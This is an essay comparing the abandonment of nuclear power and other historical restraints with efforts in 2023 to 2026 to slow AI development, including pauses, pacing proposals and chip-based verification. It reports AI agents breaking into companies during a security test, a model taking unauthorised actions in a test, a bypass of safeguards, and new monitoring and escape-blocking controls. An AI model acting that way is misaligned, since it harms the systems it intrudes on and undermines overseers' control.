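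The effects of giving up nuclear power can be studied more closely in Germany, because it closed existing plants. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to model how power stations would have run if Germany had not shut reactors after Fukushima. In a 2019 working paper, they found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

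Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to 60,000 across a much wider area. Even at the highest figure, it would have taken about 30 Chernobyls to cause as many deaths as the 1.8 million that Kharecha and Hansen estimate nuclear power prevented.

### Were the substitutes really as good?

The claim that other fuels made nuclear power easy to refuse has some merit. France had little coal, oil or gas and built reactors quickly, while the United States and Germany had plenty of coal and found it easier to stop.

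But Italy also had little fuel of its own and gave up nuclear power anyway, which left it heavily dependent on imported gas and electricity. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, yet it gradually shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. By 2013 the government estimated the extra fuel bill at more than three trillion yen a year, roughly $35 billion. Japan accepted that expense and left most of its reactors idle for years, though it could afford to, and no rival was about to use cheap electricity to conquer it.

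Barnett and colleagues describe the substitutes as "nearly as cheap", but coal looked like a good substitute on a utility's accounts because those accounts left out much of the harm to people who breathed the smoke. If utilities had paid for the deaths, few would have called coal nearly as cheap. So the substitute explanation is partly right. Substitutes helped the people who refused nuclear power keep the lights on, but refusing was easy because they could overlook most of the harm that resulted.

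### The revival, and what the refusal cost

Governments have been changing their minds about nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and President Trump ordered regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, aiming to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In October 2025 the US government and the owners of Westinghouse announced plans for at least $80 billion of new reactors. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 and which its owner hopes to restart in 2027. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident.

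Outside Asia, most of this is still only planned. In mid-2025 China was building about half of the 60-odd reactors under construction worldwide, and the United States was building no large ones.

Nuclear power is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people always push forward. Voters, regulators and protesters in several rich democracies held back a working technology with an industry behind it, without a world government or even a treaty. Market conditions were part of the reason in America, but they don't explain why Austria never opened its Zwentendorf plant or why Germany decided to close plants that were already running.

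Someone who thinks we should push forward can cite the same history. Caution about nuclear power probably killed far more people than it saved, and it has made climate change harder to control. Reactors can go badly wrong, but the mistake was to judge them without asking what would take their place, when some evidence on the alternatives was already available. In 1973, Lester Lave and Linnea Freeburg compared the health effects of coal and nuclear power and found coal worse. Five years later, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in a referendum that did not cover what would replace it. Their utilities then replaced it with a coal-fired power station a few miles away, at Dürnrohr.

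## Attempts to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

People who want to slow AI face a different problem from Austrian voters, who could reject a finished reactor at a single site. The AI systems they want to hold back have not been built yet, and the companies developing them already earn billions of dollars from weaker ones. In March 2023 advocates of a slowdown asked for a six-month pause, and no company agreed. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that the work was going too fast.

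### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also called on governments to force a pause if the companies would not stop. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the letter received over 33,000 signatures.

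No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched an AI company in July. The next generation of models took longer than the six months to build, so nobody released one clearly stronger than GPT-4 in that time. The public saw something like a pause, although companies were still training new models.

Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said how to use the time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reply to people who wanted the time for laboratory work, but the signers also wanted it for shared rules and outside audits, which don't require a dangerous model to study.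 Three years later, the companies were urgently asking for much the same measures.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed. In the organisers' polling, 64% of Americans agreed with the general idea and 5% preferred the status quo.

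The 2023 letter covered every model above a certain level and had a date on which the pause could end. The 2025 statement covered only superintelligence, so companies could have gone on improving medical software or chatbots. It had conditions instead of a date, but its signers did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much agreement was enough. California's law on new reactors also had a condition that sounded reasonable, and nobody had met it after almost 50 years. A condition that is never met may satisfy people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but people who want a delay rather than relinquishment should want one that can be met.

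The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government adopted the proposal.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could manage. It dropped that promise in the third version, in February 2026. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but may not adopt alone. In return, the company promised more openness, including regular public reports on risk.

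The company's reason was that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the careful developer adds little danger by continuing, and the developer making that judgment would lose money by stopping. The episode also shows that a company's promise about its future conduct gives little assurance when the company can rewrite it.

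### Washington suspends two models

The US government was the first to impose a real interruption in 2026. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This alarmed the Trump administration enough that it began acting as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Within days its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

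The government soon used such a power on Anthropic itself. In June it imposed export controls on the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the government restricted and released models with few rules and little transparency.

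These orders count against the view that nobody can slow AI. They required no treaty or new law, and they covered some of the industry's most valuable products. But those models already existed. A company that cannot sell its latest model can still train the next one, so a ban on release may do nothing to slow research.

### The July break-in and "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,300 signers.

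The signers warned that AI research might soon become largely automated and outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

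In the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz endorses the statement and gives these counts from its first day.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signers counted | Employees listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

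Most employees did not sign, but many of the most senior ones did, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

Such a broad range of people could sign the request because preparing to slow down commits nobody to doing it. One OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, wanted to be ready for an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent.

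Nate Soares thought the signers had been too lenient towards their own industry. He pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others above 90%, and said that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. In his view, phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of ordinary security problems while many signers were thinking of extinction. He is probably right about the wording, but the companies ignored the blunter 2025 statement, and blunter wording here would have attracted fewer signers from inside them, whose names made this statement news.

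### Two training pauses

Both leading American developers did more that summer than the statement asked. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in. Anthropic revealed in early September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents involving its own models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts.

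| Slowdown in 2026 | Who decided | What it covered | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | All access to both models | Several weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | US government | Full release | A delay, then restricted tiers |
| OpenAI's pause | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's pause | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |

The companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

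Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His complaint about predictability is fair because each company decided for itself when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's pause only when the company told them.

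The companies' written promises did not reliably predict their actions. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February, then paused in the summer. OpenAI still had a policy of stopping development if a model reached a risk level it called "critical". Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Both companies acted because an accident frightened the people in charge. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

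### What the companies committed to in September

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until there were shared safety standards. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

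Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The essay includes a demand for a global slowdown, as newspapers reported, but Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of his plan's three steps.

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
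2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei said some kinds of coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles. Competition law, for example, restricts what rivals can agree on.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

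The first step produces information but does not by itself slow AI development. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors can call on a regulator with legal powers, but Amodei gave the evaluators no power to stop a training run. Their work still matters for the other two steps, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of development without knowing how fast the companies are moving.

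Altman agreed the same day that the industry had to "pace the frontier" and promised to let outside evaluators in (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Four of the most powerful people in AI had endorsed a slowdown within a day, but none had said how much their company would slow down.

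### The charge of self-interest

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya answered that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Open-source AI here loosely means models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic had already said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. But it did want two policies that would hurt its competitors. It wanted a crackdown on *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one, and it wanted the United States to stop selling the most advanced chips to China.

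The essay gives critics some support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front can easily support a rule that preserves the current ranking. Musk also had an interest in agreeing, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

Self-interest explains less about the evaluators and the training pause, because both risked bad news while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a reputation for caution may also attract staff and customers, and Amodei says openly that he relies on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

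Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example on safety without being first, though he thinks the example would then have less influence. Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the acceleration, because he thinks even the industry's best safety practices are far from good enough.

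### Trump's changing position

President Trump at first denounced the September warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" against AI. But on 29 September he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

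Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution. The accord sets no limit on how fast AI is developed, though it mentions possible future laws, which could be stricter. On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI act more independently, while Altman said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

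Trump moved a little further in November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His administration had already taken two models off the market by then, so he seems to object less to stopping a model than to being bound by a rule about when to do it.

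### Fourteen days

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and limits on the overall pace of AI development. He wanted states to remain free to go further, and companies to be liable for harm even if they had followed the law. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so his support a few days later for a verified global freeze that included China was a bigger concession than it might seem.

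Amodei also gave the first figure for how much Anthropic would slow down by itself. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time and that Anthropic had also delayed its next model.

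Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI began to improve itself fully. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

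A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a company finishes a leading model every 91 days, and its research goes at half speed during the wait because staff have to use the previous model. Each wait then adds seven days, so a generation takes 98 days instead of 91. Häggström's car would slow from 90 km/h to about 84.

The wait could still be useful because it also gives researchers two weeks to study a model before it helps build its successor, when problems in the model may be easier to deal with. Two weeks is short for that too. When Anthropic's model found a faster attack on a weakened cipher, two specialists needed nearly a month to check that one result.

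### What had changed by December

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in October. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls to slow down. The contrast is fair, but his essay had come out only a month earlier, and the models available in October came mostly from work done before it, so the estimate shows how much slowing is still to be done but not whether the September promises failed.

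The 14-day wait looks very small by comparison. In the example above, doubling the speed would have cut the time between models from 182 days to 91. The wait would add back seven of the 91 days saved.

On 18 November, two months after Hassabis had agreed on the need for a slower pace, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. The count is only weak evidence about the pace of research, since some releases are just cheaper versions. But you could not tell from the products on sale that autumn that the industry's leaders wanted to slow down. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of a model called Astra over cybersecurity concerns, and by November it was selling an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

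Governments mostly agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls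 for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

The hotline could matter most, because it connects the two countries that would have to enforce a slowdown. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. But while a hotline helps governments respond to accidents, it does not limit what they build.

### Which promises changed what people did

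The training pauses changed behaviour most directly, but only for weeks. The outside evaluators may have a more lasting effect. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, and it let METR publish evidence that the company was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. It also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Some secrecy may be necessary for that reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

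Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement is known to have stopped any work. They may have made it easier for people inside the industry to say similar things later, but the break-in is a simpler explanation for when they did. Nothing in the White House accord or the Paris Call would force a company to slow down, so it would be hard to credit either document if a signatory did.

The events of 2023 to 2026 mostly support the prediction that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. People who believed the work was dangerous, and who had the authority to stop it at their own companies, stopped part of it briefly and then resumed. The money involved helps explain why. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, after warning investors in a leaked draft of its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic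 or existential risks to humanity".

The same events weaken the stronger belief that competition rules out any restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic are bitter rivals, yet each paused some training without a treaty, a law or a promise from China. A lead of a few months, which is what Bostrom thought the front-runner had, is long enough for a pause of a few weeks but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. These pauses don't show whether companies would accept a delay that long if their rivals had to accept it too.

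The record also offers some support for the view that society learns from accidents. The July break-in did limited damage, and within weeks it had led to pauses, better monitoring and a public argument about how fast to develop AI. But the companies acted only after the accident, although their own researchers had warned about such behaviour for years. A signer of "Pacing the Frontier" who posts as Roon and is widely believed to work at OpenAI wondered whether the pauses were a success for the statement, and added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

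## What the cases have in common and how AI differs

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly. Six historical cases are a small sample for learning what makes restraint last, and another writer might have picked six different ones. Two research projects have looked for more cases.

### A list of about 160 cases

Matthijs Maas has been collecting cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology within their reach. Maas said in an online comment that the list had about 160 candidates and that many needed much more study.

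Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog sorts a sample of these cases by cause. Some delays happened because nobody saw the opportunity, or because people misunderstood the law. Others came from government orders or from officials fighting each other, which held up India's nuclear weapons programme. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas says they declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Early investment in hardware that suited a different approach to AI may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, by decades. Governments deliberately dropped other projects, including an early Soviet version of the internet and, because of the risks and treaty commitments, American nuclear-powered cruise missiles.

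Maas thinks even a long list probably understates how often people hold back. A weapon rejected in committee is much less likely to be remembered than one that was built, such as the hydrogen bomb. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 technologies, built 60 and dropped 40, and historians know about all 60 that were built but only ten that were dropped. Governments would then appear to have built 86% of the technologies they considered, when they actually built 60%. This distortion is separate from the one about survival, since it would exist even if no technology could kill anyone.

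People may also misread the cases they do know about. Maas says that when a state gives up a promising weapon, observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable.

Sometimes they are right to assume that. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, doubted the story about masculine cars and pointed out that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Electric cars in 1910 could not go far, which is a simpler explanation for why people bought petrol ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, also doubts two often-cited examples of successful bans, China's on overseas trade and the Ottoman Empire's on printing. Historians dispute what each ban covered, how long it lasted and what effect it had.

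Even if half of Maas's candidates turned out to be invalid, the other 80 would still disprove the claim that people always push forward. But the useful cases for AI are those in which the technology worked, somebody badly wanted it, and the whole world held back rather than just one or two countries, and there may be very few of them.

### Technologies that somebody had reason to want

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harm that would not directly affect them. This should exclude technologies that people passed up because they offered little benefit. Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates in detail for the project: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

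Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would cost $1–10 billion a year and could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country has done it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. There is little research because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding scarce, and because environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

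In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss at between 100,000 and a million lives. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) attributes much of the caution to the incentives of regulators and ethics boards, who get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well.

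Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but drug companies might not have earned much more from them. The doubt is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could cover the full cost alone and still benefit. But most of that gain is decades away, and so far opposition has mainly stopped experiments.

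AI companies can charge for what they make, which gives them an incentive that Korzekwa doubts people had in the other cases. But he expects one finding from those cases to apply to AI, that social norms can outweigh very large incentives. An oil executive who secretly paid to dim the sun would look like a Bond villain, and Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about anyone who broke the rules to build AI.

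But the geoengineering taboo worked in a small field at an early stage, and it was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. AI research already has a huge literature and many people whose careers depend on it, so a taboo would have to be far stronger to work.

### The six cases beside AI

The features that might explain why people held back, or failed to, differ widely between the cases.

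| Technology | Expected advantage | Substitutes | Who could build it | Ease of checking | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Decisive in war | For some, a nuclear-armed ally | One country at first, many later | Fairly easy for large plants and tests | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons, for those who had them | Many countries | Very hard | Sverdlovsk outbreak |
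| Recombinant DNA | Large, but unknown in 1974 | Few | A few laboratories | Easy among scientists who knew each other | None |
| Mirror life | Modest, as far as anyone knows | Other ways to make mirror drugs | Nobody yet | Untested | None |
| Human cloning | Small | IVF and donors | A few specialist teams | Moderate | Sick and dead cloned animals |
| Nuclear power | Large | Coal and gas | Dozens of countries | Very easy | Chernobyl and Fukushima |
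| Advanced AI | Possibly decisive, with large profits on the way | Narrower AI, for some uses | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Possible for large training runs, hard for research | Cyberattacks that did limited damage |

The results differ just as widely.

| Technology | Who imposed restraint | How long it has held | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Individual governments, their allies and a treaty | Since 1970 for most countries, never for the first builders | A possible deterrent |
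| Biological weapons | The US government, then a treaty | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated for 20 years | Very little for nuclear powers |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then a funding agency | Seven months, then several years of strict rules | Some delay to research and medicines |
| Mirror life | Scientists and funders | Since December 2024 | Research plans and grants |
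| Human cloning | National laws, ethics boards and doctors | Since 1997 | Little, because few people wanted it |
| Nuclear power | Voters, regulators and protesters, helped by weak demand | Decades, though a revival has begun | Between tens of thousands and millions of deaths, depending on the estimate |
| Advanced AI | Two companies and the US government | Weeks at a time | Little so far |

Restraint lasted longest where people expected to gain little or had an alternative. Nuclear power is the main exception. Giving it up did great harm, but most of the victims were people who breathed coal smoke and never knew what had harmed them. No government in these cases knowingly gave up a decisive advantage while a rival kept it. With only six cases, any of these patterns could be a coincidence.

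Visible harm seems less important than people often suppose. Biologists paused in 1974 though no one had been harmed, and in 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that had not yet been used in battle. But the ban took little from soldiers, who had other ways to stop an enemy.

AI looks hard to give up because people expect a large advantage from it, and Maas adds further reasons to be pessimistic about restraint. Past technologies were easier to drop when development was long, uncertain and unprofitable along the way, when a single institution was in charge, or when the public disliked them. Developers of mirror life would have nothing to sell until the organism was finished, whereas AI companies sell products at every intermediate step, and several of them compete. The public dislikes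 AI more than it did when Maas wrote in 2022, but hundreds of millions of people use it every week.

Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI. Korzekwa points out that someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them would remove about half the problem. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, it would not be enough for restraint to work as well as it did for nuclear power, which still left hundreds of reactors running.

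Sandberg's survey of bans gives more reason for hope. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre, so AI meets at least the first condition for a ban to work, although a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

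### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues for "building the brakes", or preparing to slow AI down in case that proves necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid saying what they would do in futures where humanity survives only by slowing down, if they accept that some such futures are realistic. He writes that without brakes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

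Accepting this argument commits people to much less than supporting a pause does. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that a slowdown will be needed can support preparing for one while opposing starting it now, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. The preparations carry risks, though, because a government that can stop dangerous AI can also stop a rival's harmless AI.

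In *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose this option before they decide to use it. (He is not the Barnett who cofounded Mechanize.) The paper sorts the ways of losing it by how reversible they are. Governments that refuse inspections can change their minds. Advanced chips that have spread to thousands of small owners would be hard to collect. Discoveries about how to train AI more efficiently, or the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. Nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early, starting by tracking chips.

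Chips are the best place to start because a handful of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines from even fewer suppliers. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a bank card. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore far easier than controlling it later, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

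Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous successor. In October, METR found that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that some models may already be close to having this ability. If so, limits on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how companies use their existing models.

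### How fast a hidden project could catch up

The main weakness of controlling chips is that AI developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. If the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power and access to their best methods would have to become ten times as efficient to match them. At that rate, this would take a little over three halvings, or about 2.2 years.

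The estimates Barnett collects range much more widely, from a threefold to a 60-fold fall each year. A pause might also slow progress, because fewer people would work on it and they would have fewer chips for experiments.

| Share of the leaders' computing power that a hidden project has | Need halves every 8 months | Need halves every 16 months | Need falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 0.6 years |
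| 1% | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 1.7 years |

Finding another 90% of the hidden chips adds more than two years at the slower rates and about six months at the fastest. Restrictions on chips could therefore support a pause of a few years, but a pause of decades would also need limits on research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to be sure nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research would be frightening in itself.

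*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, is meant to limit both. It sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would also outlaw some AI research.

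The limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. But a fixed limit weakens quickly as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled in a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what took 3 × 10²⁴ before, about three-quarters of what DeepSeek-R1 used. If efficiency rose 60-fold, the same run could do what once took about 15 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft allows for changing the limits, but governments would have to keep agreeing to lower them.

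Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is longer than any pause so far. If both countries halted without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the halt might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

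### Checking that rivals comply

Anyone verifying an agreement on AI would have to check several things about each member. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as separate questions where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether safety test results are genuine.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

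The sensors would work rather like an audit. A company declares every job its chips have done. Inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check the results. They then compare the total computing power that the declared jobs should have used with the amount that the data centre's power consumption implies. If the second figure is much higher, the company has been doing something it did not declare.

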